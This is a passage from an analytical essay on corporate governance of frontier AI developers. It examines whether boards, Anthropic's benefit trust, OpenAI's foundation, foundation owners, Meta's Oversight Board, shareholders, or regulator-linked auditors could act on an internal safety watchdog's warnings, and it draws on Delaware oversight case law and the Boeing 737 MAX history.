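Directors have no equivalent of Congress's committee staff, so they would depend mostly on the internal audit team to pursue a report. Schuett suggested starting with a head of audit and two full-time auditors, then adding a few more over two years. A team that small would have to choose its subjects carefully. Gomez and colleagues put the average gap between major model releases at about 110 days, while even a rapid audit of a single problem takes six to eight weeks.

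Directors without a technical background will find some audits much easier to judge than others. They can easily follow a report on whether the right people approved a release. Gomez and colleagues warn that this kind of audit can stop reflecting what is happening in the systems themselves. The credit agency Equifax had risk registers and written procedures before its 2017 data breach, but it failed to fix software weaknesses it already knew about. If its directors had checked only the paperwork, they could have concluded that everything was in order.

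Managers can also influence what reaches the board. Caputo found in 2024 that OpenAI's chief executive, after consulting the directors, appointed the members of the safety group whose assessments the board relied on. If the company's testers reported a danger and the group disagreed, the group could recommend doing nothing. Members served for a year, and the rules did not protect them from removal. Caputo proposed that the board ratify appointments to the group, and that the company protect its members from dismissal and set aside money for its work that did not depend on the company's growth. OpenAI also set up a board committee for safety and security that year, but even a better committee would still have read reports from people the chief executive had chosen.

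### A founder with most of the votes

Directors are least independent where the chief executive controls their election. Mark Zuckerberg holds more than 50% of the votes at Meta with less than 15% of its shares, according to Weinberg. Meta signed the Accord, so its committee is supposed to make sure that managers fix the problems auditors find. Even if the committee's members have no business ties to Zuckerberg, he can decide whether they stay on the board. It is as if an agency head could choose the members of the congressional committee that oversees the agency.

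Weinberg reports that Elon Musk also has shares with extra votes at SpaceX, whose representatives attended the December meeting on the Accord. Anthropic's founders have 50.1% of the votes on many matters but cannot use those votes to elect the directors the trust chooses.

A controlling founder also weakens any charter rule that requires the committee's consent to dismiss the head of audit. If the chief executive can replace the committee, the rule only adds a step, because he can first appoint directors who will consent.

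That extra step could still be useful, because at a listed company it would be hard to take in secret. US securities rules require a listed company to disclose when a director resigns over a disagreement about its operations or policies, and to publish any letter the director writes about it. A director at Meta who objected to an unsafe release could not outvote Zuckerberg's shares but could resign and tell the public why. However, each director can use this power only once, and using it leaves the committee without the member most willing to object.

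### What the law did for audit committees

Supporters of board oversight can reply that directors had similar weaknesses in financial reporting until the law gave them specific duties. The New York Stock Exchange has required listed American companies to have audit committees since 1978. Mark Beasley's *An Empirical Analysis of the Relation Between the Board of Director Composition and Financial Statement Fraud* (1996) compared 75 companies that had committed accounting fraud with 75 similar companies that had not. The companies without fraud had a larger share of outside directors, but having an audit committee made no significant difference.

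Who sat on the committee seemed to matter more. April Klein's *Audit Committee, Board of Director Characteristics, and Earnings Management* (2002) found that companies with more independent audit committees had fewer unusual accounting adjustments, a common sign that managers have manipulated profits. This correlation may exist only because well-run companies choose more independent directors. Expertise was not enough by itself either. A former accounting professor chaired the audit committee at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts.

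Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the following year, which settled several matters that the Accord leaves to the companies.

| | Audit committee under Sarbanes-Oxley | Safety committee under the Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who may sit on it | Only directors with no consulting fees from the company and no affiliation with it | "Independent" directors, without a definition |
| Who hires the outside auditor | The committee | The company |
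| Complaints from staff | The committee must set up a confidential channel | No provision |
| Money for advisers | The company must pay for those the committee chooses | No provision |
| Penalty for ignoring the rules | The company can lose its stock-market listing | None |

Audit committees appear to have improved after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Jeffrey Cohen, Ganesh Krishnamoorthy and Arnold Wright interviewed 30 experienced auditors for *Corporate Governance in the Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Era* (2010). The auditors described committees as more active, knowledgeable and powerful than before the Act. Auditors in the researchers' earlier interviews had often considered the committees ineffective. But the later group also said that managers still had a strong say in hiring and dismissing the outside auditor, a decision the Act had given to the committee.

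These interviews support the reply, but they record the impressions of people who work with the committees. The Act also created a regulator for auditors and made chief executives certify their companies' accounts, so the improvement cannot all be due to the committees' new duties. Financial auditors also had the advantage of detailed, widely accepted accounting standards, whereas a safety committee would have fewer agreed standards to apply. When a company corrects its published accounts, everyone can see that something went wrong, but a safety committee's mistakes might stay hidden until a model caused harm.

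A similar law for AI could still fix much of what is wrong with the Accord's fourth layer by defining independence, letting the committee choose the auditor and giving the committee a budget for technical staff. It would do less to limit a controlling founder's power. Sarbanes-Oxley already requires the members of Meta's audit committee to be independent of the company, but Zuckerberg's votes still decide whether they are re-elected.

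## Can a benefit trust or a controlling foundation play it?

A chief executive with enough votes can choose the directors who oversee him. A benefit trust can prevent that. It has no financial stake in the company but holds rights over it, such as the right to elect directors, which it uses for a stated purpose. Anthropic has such a trust. A charitable foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, though it also owns a large part of the company. Either body could replace directors who ignored a watchdog's report.

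### Who elects Anthropic's directors

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Its *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes an independent body of five "financially disinterested" people who would gradually gain the right to select most of the company's board. The trust's power comes from a special class of shares, Class T, which at first elected one of five directors and was due to elect three as time passed or the company raised more money, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

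The trust survived Anthropic's stock market listing. The company's shares, sold at $83 each, began trading on 19 November 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the sale raised a record $81.3 billion. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before selling shares to the public, describes five classes of stock.

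| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | One per share | Yes |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors (four of seven) | No |
| F | The seven co-founders, through a company called Founder LLC | 50.1% on general matters, including the other three directors | No |
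| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | No |

The trust does not run the company or set its strategy, and it cannot dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. Trustees who wanted to stop a release would have to persuade the four directors they elect, or replace them, and those four would then have to outvote the other three. That could change the company's direction over several months, but it would do little about a model due for release within days.

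The trust also has to keep its board seats filled. It gained the right to elect three of five directors in November 2024, but Anthropic didn't announce that the trust's appointees had become a majority until April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan joined the board. By early October, one of the trust's four seats was empty again. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the chief executive broke ties under the rules then in force. If the trust's three directors had opposed a release and the other three had supported it, Dario Amodei would have decided. With the fourth seat filled, the trust's directors could have outvoted the others 4–3.

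The trustees went about 17 months without the board majority they were entitled to, which suggests they did not expect to need it soon. They may still have been right to take their time, since good directors are hard to find.

Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four can decide (Protos, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If they cannot agree, the share generally follows the votes of Class A holders (Libnanews, *Anthropic*). Dario Amodei therefore does not control 50.1% of the votes by himself, although he also votes shares belonging to two charities (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

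The founders also have large financial stakes in the company. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares for each of them, including some stock options, worth about $20 billion per founder at the offer price. The trust is useful because its members have no such stake.

If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a further 450-day period begins, after which the company takes back the Class F share without payment. The trust would then keep its seats, and Class A holders would elect the other directors. The board would also divide into three groups serving three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which would slow any attempt to take over the company by buying shares.

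### What the trustees get to see

Class T stock entitles the trustees to advance notice of certain board actions that could materially affect the company. That helps only with decisions that reach the board. The October 2024 edition of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, went further. When the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who administered the policy, decided that a model was safe enough to proceed, they had to send their decision and the supporting evidence to the board and the trust before going ahead, but they did not need the trust's agreement.

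Safety staff had no such line to the trustees. The same edition let employees report suspected breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and provided for reports about that officer to go to the board, but it did not mention reports to the trust. According to *The Filing*, an unsigned blog post on thesythesis.ai, Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the trust can now request an outside review of the company's risk reports. Such a review would let the trustees check what managers tell them, but they would first need a reason to be suspicious, which a watchdog with a written right to contact them could provide.

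### Who could overrule the trust

Anthropic designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust so that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 essay, argued that this could leave the trust without real authority. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, replied that Amazon and Google owned no voting shares, so their holdings would not count towards the majority.

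The company's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document, later gave outsiders a better idea of the rules. Changing the provisions on the trust required a special shareholder vote and the approval of at least 75% of the board, according to ailabwatch, in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. From November 2025, the shareholder vote could pass with either 75% of the voting common stock held by the founders or 85% of all voting power, according to an automated summary in Longterm Wiki's *Source Check* (2026).

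The board requirement gave the trust some protection. On a board of five, 75% means four directors, so at least two of the three the trust could elect would have had to agree. ailabwatch thought the certificate's other safeguards looked like a real attempt to make the trust independent.

Those numbers come from an earlier certificate, which Anthropic has since amended. loops found no provision in the September 2026 version that let shareholders override the trust, and inferred that any such provision must be in the trust agreement, which is not public. The blogger thezvi read the October 2026 filing and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also cautioned that the trust's hold on one of its four seats is "trickier" than on the others. Without that seat, its directors would be a minority.

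If this reading is right, the main threat to the trust now comes from Anthropic's founders and staff, who could overrule the trustees and would be most affected by a decision to hold back a model. Early critics worried about Amazon, Google and other investors, who now have little say. At OpenAI in 2023, staff had to threaten to leave before the board gave way, but Anthropic's founders and staff may be able to get the same result with a vote.

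Employees might not side with the founders, though. Their Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, according to thezvi, so those who have pledged the most have the most influence. They may care more about the company's mission than their colleagues do. But their charities receive less when the share price falls, and they could persuade themselves that a quick release would save lives.

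Another weakness is who can hold the trustees to their duties. The company can enforce the trust agreement, and so can groups of shareholders who have owned enough stock for long enough, according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a version of the same analysis on the forum LessWrong. The post includes a secondhand claim that this is normal under Delaware law and matters only if the trustees break the rules. Even so, these enforcers have a financial reason to complain if the trust does too much, and much less reason to complain if it does nothing.

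### A trust without AI researchers

The first trustees included two people with a background in AI safety. Paul Christiano had led research on making AI systems do what people want, and Jason Matheny ran RAND, a policy research organisation. Both had left by spring 2024, Matheny because of a potential conflict of interest or the appearance of one.

Later trustees have included Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice; and Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chair whose appointment Anthropic announced in 2026. Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health leader, chairs the trust. thezvi calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports a similar complaint that at least one director chosen by the trust has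 shown no visible interest in catastrophic risks.

Anthropic answers that the trust combines several kinds of expertise. The S-1 lists AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise among them. This answer has some merit. Cuéllar helped lead a 2025 study of frontier AI policy for the governor of California, and Bernanke spent eight years running an institution that politicians often wanted to influence. Trustees who mainly choose directors also need to be good judges of people.

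Like directors without a technical background, though, such trustees would struggle to decide whom to believe if a watchdog said a test had been badly designed and the company's scientists disagreed. The trustees would need technical staff or outside experts who did not depend on Anthropic's managers.

The trustees' independence from managers is more convincing. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, so the chief executive cannot simply dismiss one who causes trouble. But a trustee who wants another term needs the other trustees' support, and there are so few of them that two or three who dislike conflict could quietly drop a more confrontational colleague.

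### OpenAI's foundation

When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its nonprofit parent became the OpenAI Foundation and its business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The foundation can appoint and remove all the company's directors, whereas Anthropic's trust controls only four of seven seats. The foundation also received a stake of about 26% in the company, then worth some $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

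The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the reorganisation because state law makes them responsible for protecting charitable assets. Kathy Jennings of Delaware issued a statement of no objection, and Rob Bonta of California signed a memorandum of understanding with the company. Both relied on commitments about safety.

The foundation's most important power lies with its Safety and Security Committee, which can require OpenAI to reduce a risk and can halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Anthropic's trustees have no comparable power. A watchdog that had found a problem with one model could ask the committee to stop that model, without anyone having to replace a director or dismiss a chief executive.

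OpenAI also promised that its directors would consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding questions of safety and security. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and receives the information its directors get. The company must notify the attorneys general before making significant changes to its governance.

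These rules leave a gap because the two boards overlap. When the reorganisation took effect, the only foundation director without a seat on the company's board was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the committee. The directors who sat on both boards included Sam Altman, the chief executive. OpenAI promised that within a year at least two foundation directors, including Kolter, would have no seat on the company's board. With only two such directors, a watchdog that objected to a decision by the company's board would still be appealing mostly to people who had taken part in it.

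Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask OpenAI to delay a release until the company had dealt with a risk. He would not say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings were confidential. A veto can affect managers' behaviour even if it is never used, but outsiders cannot tell whether the committee is influencing managers this way or simply always agreeing with them.

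The committee also needs its own sources of information. When OpenAI gave it more independence in September 2024, the company said its leadership would brief the committee on safety evaluations before major releases. Kolter has the technical background to question a briefing, but he also needs to know what it left out, and an internal watchdog reporting directly to him could tell him.

The foundation's wealth also complicates its role, because its charitable budget depends on OpenAI's value. If a delay reduced that value by 5%, the foundation would lose about $6.5 billion, at the 2025 valuation, that it could otherwise have spent on its charitable work. Its directors would not lose that money personally, and they have promised to ignore shareholders' interests on questions of safety. But they might still talk themselves out of a difficult decision by thinking of the patients whose research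 the money could have funded.

Under OpenAI's arrangement, but not Anthropic's, the two attorneys general can go to court if the foundation neglects its charitable purpose. Both are elected, so they have something to gain from confronting a rich technology company. Neither office is set up to judge a dispute about a model's capabilities, so they are better placed to enforce a promise than to decide whether a release is safe.

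### Why would a trustee pick a fight?

Madison relied on politicians' ambition to check power, but trustees have no voters to impress. If they stopped a dangerous model, they would get as little credit as directors would and make enemies of people they work with.

Their lack of a financial stake does not solve this problem. Like paying directors only in cash, it removes a reason to stay silent without adding a reason to act. Their remaining motives to act are a sense of duty and concern for a reputation that a catastrophe would damage. These can be strong, but it is hard to predict when they will outweigh the wish to avoid trouble.

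The possibility of being overruled makes trustees even less likely to act. As an invented example, suppose they value stopping a dangerous release at 10 and avoiding a public fight with the founders at 4. If they were sure to win, they would gain 6 by acting. If their chance of winning is *p*, they expect to gain 10*p* − 4, so they act only when *p* is above 0.4. Trustees who think the founders and staff would overrule them two times out of three would keep quiet, even if they believed the watchdog.

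In the earlier example, the watchdog reported problems only if the second principal acted on more than 40% of its reports. Trustees who avoid a fight they expect to lose would act on fewer reports, so the watchdog would soon tell them about fewer problems, and they might take that as a sign that all was well.

### Danish foundations

Denmark has much longer experience of companies whose controlling owner has no shareholders of its own. These owners, called industrial foundations, are self-governing bodies that control a business, usually because a founder donated the shares. The Carlsberg Foundation dates from 1876, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the drug company Novo Nordisk. Foundation boards mostly choose their own members, and a government agency, the Danish Business Authority, supervises the foundations.

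The evidence doesn't suggest that foundation-owned companies drift, even though nobody in charge gets rich if they do well. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), by Steen Thomsen, Thomas Poulsen, Christa Børsting and Johan Kuhn, found that they survive longer and borrow less than other companies. Earlier studies found them about as profitable. So a board without a personal stake can look after a large company competently for decades.

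The same study found that foundation-owned companies replace their managers less often. The lower turnover may reflect patience, which is useful in an owner, but it is less reassuring if the foundation has to confront managers when a watchdog brings bad news.

In *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021), Hansmann and Thomsen studied 113 Danish foundation-owned companies between 2003 and 2008. Companies with more "managerial distance" from their foundations, a measure that depends partly on how separate the two boards are, were more profitable. This is a correlation, and the study didn't measure safety. Still, it counts against an arrangement like OpenAI's, in which nearly the same people sit on both boards.

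Danish foundations sometimes confront the boards of companies they control. In October 2025, Novo Nordisk's chair and six other directors said they would leave after failing to agree with the foundation on how quickly to change the board. The foundation held about 77% of the votes with about 28% of the shares. The foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, a former chief executive of Novo Nordisk, became the company's chair the next month.

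This is good evidence that people who answer to no electorate will use their power against a company's directors. But Novo Nordisk had been losing ground to an American rival in weight-loss drugs, and its share price had collapsed. The problem was public, and it threatened the foundation's wealth as well as the company. A foundation at an AI company would have to act while sales were rising, based on a confidential report about harm that had not happened yet, and its financial interest would give it a reason to wait.

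### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, then called Facebook, gave a narrower task to its Oversight Board, which began work in 2020 and reviews the company's decisions to remove or keep posts. The company put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to pay for the board, so managers cannot take that money back if they dislike a ruling. But managers chose the first trustees, and the board needs new money from the company when the trust runs low.

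The board's members are mostly lawyers, academics, journalists and former politicians, who have no voters to please or shares to protect. Even so, in their first five rulings, in January 2021, they overturned four of the company's decisions.

The board's procedure helps to explain this. When it accepts a case, it must reach a decision and publish its reasons, and Meta has committed to carrying out its rulings on individual posts. Voting against Meta is therefore a routine part of a member's job, whereas an Anthropic trustee who removed a director would start a crisis. The stakes are also much lower for the board, since restoring a post does Meta almost no harm.

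Meta has kept more control over policy. It must respond to the board's policy recommendations but can reject them. In January 2025 it ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board later complained that Meta had acted hastily and had not followed its usual procedure.

The board has also had trouble getting information. When it reviewed the suspension of Donald Trump's account in 2021, it asked Facebook 46 questions, and Facebook refused to answer seven. Later that year, the board said Facebook had not been fully forthcoming about a system that gave prominent users special treatment. The Wall Street Journal had revealed details of the system using documents from a whistleblower, Frances Haugen. An internal watchdog with a right to report to the board could have told it about the system without leaking anything.

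An AI company could combine this kind of routine with the stronger powers of a trust. Its rules could require the trustees to answer each serious report from the watchdog within, say, 30 days, and to publish whether they had asked for changes, leaving out dangerous technical details. Trustees could still side with management every time, but they would have to do so under their own names, which a trustee with a reputation to protect might find harder than saying nothing.

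## Can shareholders play it?

Shareholders may lose a lot of money when a company ignores its watchdog, unlike trustees who have no money in it. Boeing's investors lost billions of dollars after two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed. At most companies shareholders also elect the directors, so they can replace a board that does nothing about a warning.

A watchdog can't easily warn shareholders in private. American securities rules stop a listed company from giving important information to some investors before others, and an investor who sold shares because of a private warning could face prosecution for insider trading. A report to shareholders is therefore in effect a report to the public, including competitors and anyone who wants to exploit the weakness it describes. As a result, shareholders tend to learn of a warning late, from a leak, a lawsuit or an accident.

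### What they can do with a warning

Shareholders who think directors have ignored a problem can vote against them at the next annual meeting. Anyone who has held at least $2,000 of shares for three years can put a proposal on the agenda, but most proposals only advise the board, which can ignore them even if they pass. Investors can also sell their shares, but someone else then owns them. Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen calculated in *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021) that ethical investors' boycotts have been too small to make much difference to what companies pay for capital. Index funds can't sell a company's shares over its conduct, because they hold every company in an index.

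Delaware, the legal home of about two-thirds of the 500 largest American companies, also lets shareholders inspect company records for a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing. Its courts gradually extended this right from board minutes to emails and text messages, according to the law firm Cooley's briefing *Delaware Amends Section 220* (2025). In March 2025 the state legislature limited the right to a list of formal documents. The list includes minutes and materials from board and committee meetings but not informal emails, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (2025). A shareholder who wants more must generally show a "compelling need".

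The change makes a watchdog's reporting line more important to investors. A report that goes no further than the chief executive will usually fall outside the list, but shareholders can ask for the same report once a board committee has received it. A company might respond by keeping bad news from its directors, but the law on failed oversight makes that risky for them.

### The duty to have a channel

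In its 1996 *Caremark* decision, the Delaware Court of Chancery held that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for monitoring the company's main legal risks, and to respond to what it shows. Shareholders can sue directors who fail to do this, but they sue on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company. According to the blog post *Duty of Oversight* (2026), the judge called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win.

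Suing directors for poor oversight became somewhat easier for shareholders after the Delaware Supreme Court decided *Marchand v. Barnhill* in 2019. Four years earlier, a listeria outbreak linked to Blue Bell Creameries, a large American ice cream manufacturer, had killed three people. The company recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its workforce. A shareholder sued, and a lower court dismissed the case, but the Supreme Court revived it.

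According to the complaint, Blue Bell's board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety and no procedure for bringing concerns about it to the directors. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Delaware Supreme Court Decision in Marchand Potentially Impacts Caremark Standard* (2019) recounts that managers had seen signs of possible contamination before the outbreak and never passed them on. The defendants pointed out that government inspectors regularly visited the plants. The court replied that complying with regulations did not show that the board itself had a system for monitoring food safety.

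That ruling only allowed the claim to proceed. In February 2026 it became the first *Caremark* claim to reach trial. According to Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026), the directors were very likely to win, although their testimony had raised doubts about the company's reporting system.

Boeing's shareholders met the same pleading standard in 2021, after using the older, broader inspection right to obtain more than 44,100 documents. The judge in *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, Zurn (2021), held that they had adequately alleged that the directors had no system for overseeing aircraft safety and then ignored the warning from the first crash.

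Boeing had internal watchdogs. Its main channel for safety complaints, the Safety Review Board, passed them to middle managers and had no link to the directors. The chief compliance officer formally reported to both the chief executive and the board's audit committee. But her December 2018 risk update, less than two months after the first crash, did not list product safety as a compliance risk. These details come mostly from the shareholders' complaint, which the court had to accept as true at that stage of the case.

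Zurn also held gaps in the records against the directors. If Boeing's documents contained no evidence in the board's defence, it was reasonable to infer that none existed. Directors of a frontier developer would run the same risk if they kept safety reports off their agenda. A Delaware court would probably consider model safety as central to the developer's business as food safety was to Blue Bell's. If a model did serious harm, a board with no safety committee, no schedule for discussing safety and no route for staff warnings would have a weak defence.

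But once a channel exists, it protects directors well even when it fails to prevent an accident. After the crashes, Boeing created a safety committee of independent directors and a safety organisation that reported to it. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, and shareholders sued again. Zurn dismissed that case in August 2026, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision* (2026). She rejected the shareholders' argument that nearly every update on manufacturing risks was a warning the board had ignored. Directors are liable only if they act in bad faith, which means they know they are failing in their duty.

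Her reasoning is sensible, because a board that could be sued over every report would ask for fewer reports. But it means shareholders can do little to help the watchdog if directors read a warning, discuss it and choose wrongly. The board committees promised in the White House Accord would probably give AI companies' directors the same protection from lawsuits.

Even successful suits recover little. Boeing's directors settled the 2021 case for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to the company. The settlement covered about 1% of the cost of the crashes, which Boeing had estimated at more than $22 billion.

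### Harm that falls on strangers

Both companies' failures killed people, but the suits were about harm to the companies. Investors' losses can be much smaller than everyone else's. Suppose, for example, that a company worth $60 billion is about to release a model. The release has a 95% chance of adding $10 billion to the company's value and a 5% chance of causing an accident that bankrupts the company and does another $400 billion of damage to people who are never compensated.

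Investors' expected gain: 0.95 × $10bn − 0.05 × $60bn = $6.5bn

Strangers' expected loss: 0.05 × $400bn = $20bn

In expectation, the release makes money for investors but leaves society $13.5 billion worse off, unless the benefits to customers make up the difference. A bigger accident would not change the investors' calculation, because shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth. If a watchdog reported these odds accurately, investors who care only about returns would have a reason to support the release.

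Delaware law gives shareholders in public benefit corporations such as Anthropic a partial remedy. If the company is listed, they can sue its directors for failing to balance profit against the public interest, provided they own at least 2% of the company or $2 million of its shares, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price, $2 million bought about 24,000 shares, which a charity or pension fund could afford. But the law protects directors who made an informed decision without a personal conflict of interest, so shareholders would seldom win just by showing that the directors struck a bad balance.

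### Investors who own a bit of everything

Some shareholders bear more of the wider damage a company causes because they own part of nearly every listed company. Madison Condon argued in *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020) that such investors have a financial reason to make oil companies cut emissions, because climate change will hurt the rest of their holdings. The same argument could apply to AI companies.

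Suppose a fund owns 1% of the developer in the example and 1% of every other listed company. It expects to gain $65 million from the release, but also to lose 1% of any damage to the other companies. The fund should oppose the release if those companies would bear more than 32.5% of the $20 billion in expected damage. Their share could easily be higher than that in a cyberattack on banks and power companies. But the fund would count illness and death only as far as they reduced companies' profits. Roberto Tallarita raised a similar objection about climate change in *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (2023), arguing that much of the harm will fall outside investors' portfolios.

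The managers of these funds also have less to gain than their clients from stopping the release. If all the damage fell on listed companies, stopping it would save the fund's clients $135 million. A manager who charges 0.05% a year would earn only about $67,500 more in annual fees, which might not pay for one analyst able to understand the watchdog's report. Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst estimated in *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance* (2019) that the three largest index fund managers spent less than 0.2% of their fee income on overseeing companies.

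Some evidence suggests that these managers act anyway. *The Big Three and Corporate Carbon Emissions Around the World* (2021), by José Azar and colleagues, found that companies tended to reduce their emissions after BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street owned more of their shares. This is a correlation, and other pressures may explain it. In 2021 all three managers also supported candidates from Engine No. 1, a tiny fund that won three seats on ExxonMobil's board. But Engine No. 1 campaigned partly on Exxon's poor returns, which gave investors a financial reason to support its candidates.

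Vanguard's and BlackRock's support for social and environmental causes has fallen sharply. Vanguard backed none of the roughly 400 environmental and social proposals it voted on at American companies in the 2024 season, and BlackRock backed about 4% of those it considered worldwide. They seem unlikely to confront a fast-growing AI company over harm that hasn't happened yet.

### How investors have voted on AI

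AI proposals have done better than most social proposals, but boards opposed them and none of these passed.

| Company | Meeting | Request | Approximate support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | December 2023 | Report on AI misinformation | 21% |
| Apple | February 2024 | Report on AI use and ethical guidelines | 38% |
| Amazon | May 2024 | New board committee on AI | 10% |
| Netflix | June 2024 | Report on AI use and ethical guidelines | 43% |
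| Alphabet | June 2024 | Report on AI misinformation | 18% |
| Microsoft | December 2024 | Report on sources of AI training data | 36% |

Companies often negotiate with investors after a vote of 30% or 40%, so the larger totals matter. Alphabet's 18% is also more impressive than it looks, because two founders control most of the votes. But these proposals mainly asked for more disclosure, and none asked a company to hold back a dangerous model. Amazon's proposal came closest to giving a watchdog somewhere to take its reports, and it had the least support.

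Getting a proposal to a vote has also become harder. In November 2025, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, said they would stop reviewing most companies' reasons for excluding proposals during the coming season. Companies could then rely more on their own judgment about which proposals to leave out.

### Votes that cannot win

At some AI companies, outside investors could not win a vote even if they all voted together. Mark Zuckerberg has most of the votes at Meta, and Elon Musk has shares with extra votes at SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI.

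SpaceX has also moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas, where directors are harder to sue. Texas law presumes that directors acted in good faith, and shareholders must show fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026).

Anthropic's founders can outvote everyone else on general matters. The company warned in its prospectus that its structure could lead to decisions against investors' financial interests, according to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times. That structure may help protect a decision to delay a model, but it gives outside shareholders no way to force a delay.

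Amazon and Google are large enough to understand a technical warning and insist on an answer, but their Anthropic shares carry no ordinary votes. Their interests are also mixed. Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud computing and $110 billion on Amazon's, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi. Delaying a model would not cancel those payments, but both companies would like Anthropic to grow and buy more. Google also develops competing models, so Anthropic's managers could dismiss its safety concerns as an attempt to slow a rival, and would have good reason not to show it a confidential audit.

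Founders who hold most of the votes still have to answer to the courts. Meta's leaders settled a *Caremark* suit for $190 million over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users.

### Meta's child-safety settlement

Meta's shareholders spent years warning about harm to children. In a 2024 proposal, they asked the company to set child-safety targets and report on its progress. The proposal won about 18% of the votes. Its supporters calculated that this was a majority of the votes insiders did not control, but Zuckerberg's votes were enough to defeat it.

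In August 2026 Meta agreed to settle a lawsuit by state attorneys general who accused it of designing Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children and of hiding the risks. Meta denied the allegations. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) puts the maximum payment at $17 billion over ten years. *Meta agrees to pay up to $18B* (De Andres and Alacaci, 2026) reports a slightly higher total, of which $5.3 billion depends on TikTok and YouTube adopting similar measures.

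The settlement supports the view that shareholders can recognise a serious problem before it becomes expensive, but it also shows how little they could do about this one. The states had the power to take Meta to trial, where a former employee, Arturo Béjar, testified that the company's internal studies had found more harm to young users than it admitted publicly. Investors had raised that harm at annual meetings without forcing any comparable change.

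The amount also weakens the financial case for listening to them. Meta made about $16 billion in profit in one quarter, and at that rate $1.7 billion a year would cost it less than 3% of its profits. An investor who cared only about returns might conclude that years of resisting had been worth it, particularly if safer products would have earned less.

Under the settlement, Meta must also hire an independent auditor with broad access to information and the right to communicate with the attorneys general. If managers ignore the auditor's findings, they will have to deal with the attorneys general, whom neither Zuckerberg nor Meta's other shareholders can vote out.

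## How have company watchdogs that answer to a regulator fared in other industries?

Meta's new auditor will be able to talk to the attorneys general who sued the company. Other industries have for decades had similar arrangements, in which someone on a private firm's payroll also answers to a public authority. These authorities can do things that trustees and shareholders can't, such as ground an aircraft or close a bank.

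### Boeing engineers who worked for the regulator

An aircraft maker can't sell a new design in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies it. The FAA has too few specialists to check everything, so for more than 50 years it has let some of the manufacturers' employees do part of the checking on its behalf. Aviation regulators elsewhere do the same, because the people who design an aircraft usually know it best.

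The FAA used to individually appoint the company employees who represented it, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 it created a programme that authorised whole companies, which then chose the employees themselves. About 1,500 Boeing employees held this role, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). They had a duty to represent the FAA, but Boeing paid and supervised them, and its managers and advisers stood between them and the FAA's engineers. The FAA had wanted this separation so that its experts would receive fewer queries.

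The two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Both times, a faulty sensor caused flight software called MCAS to keep pushing the nose down until the pilots lost control.

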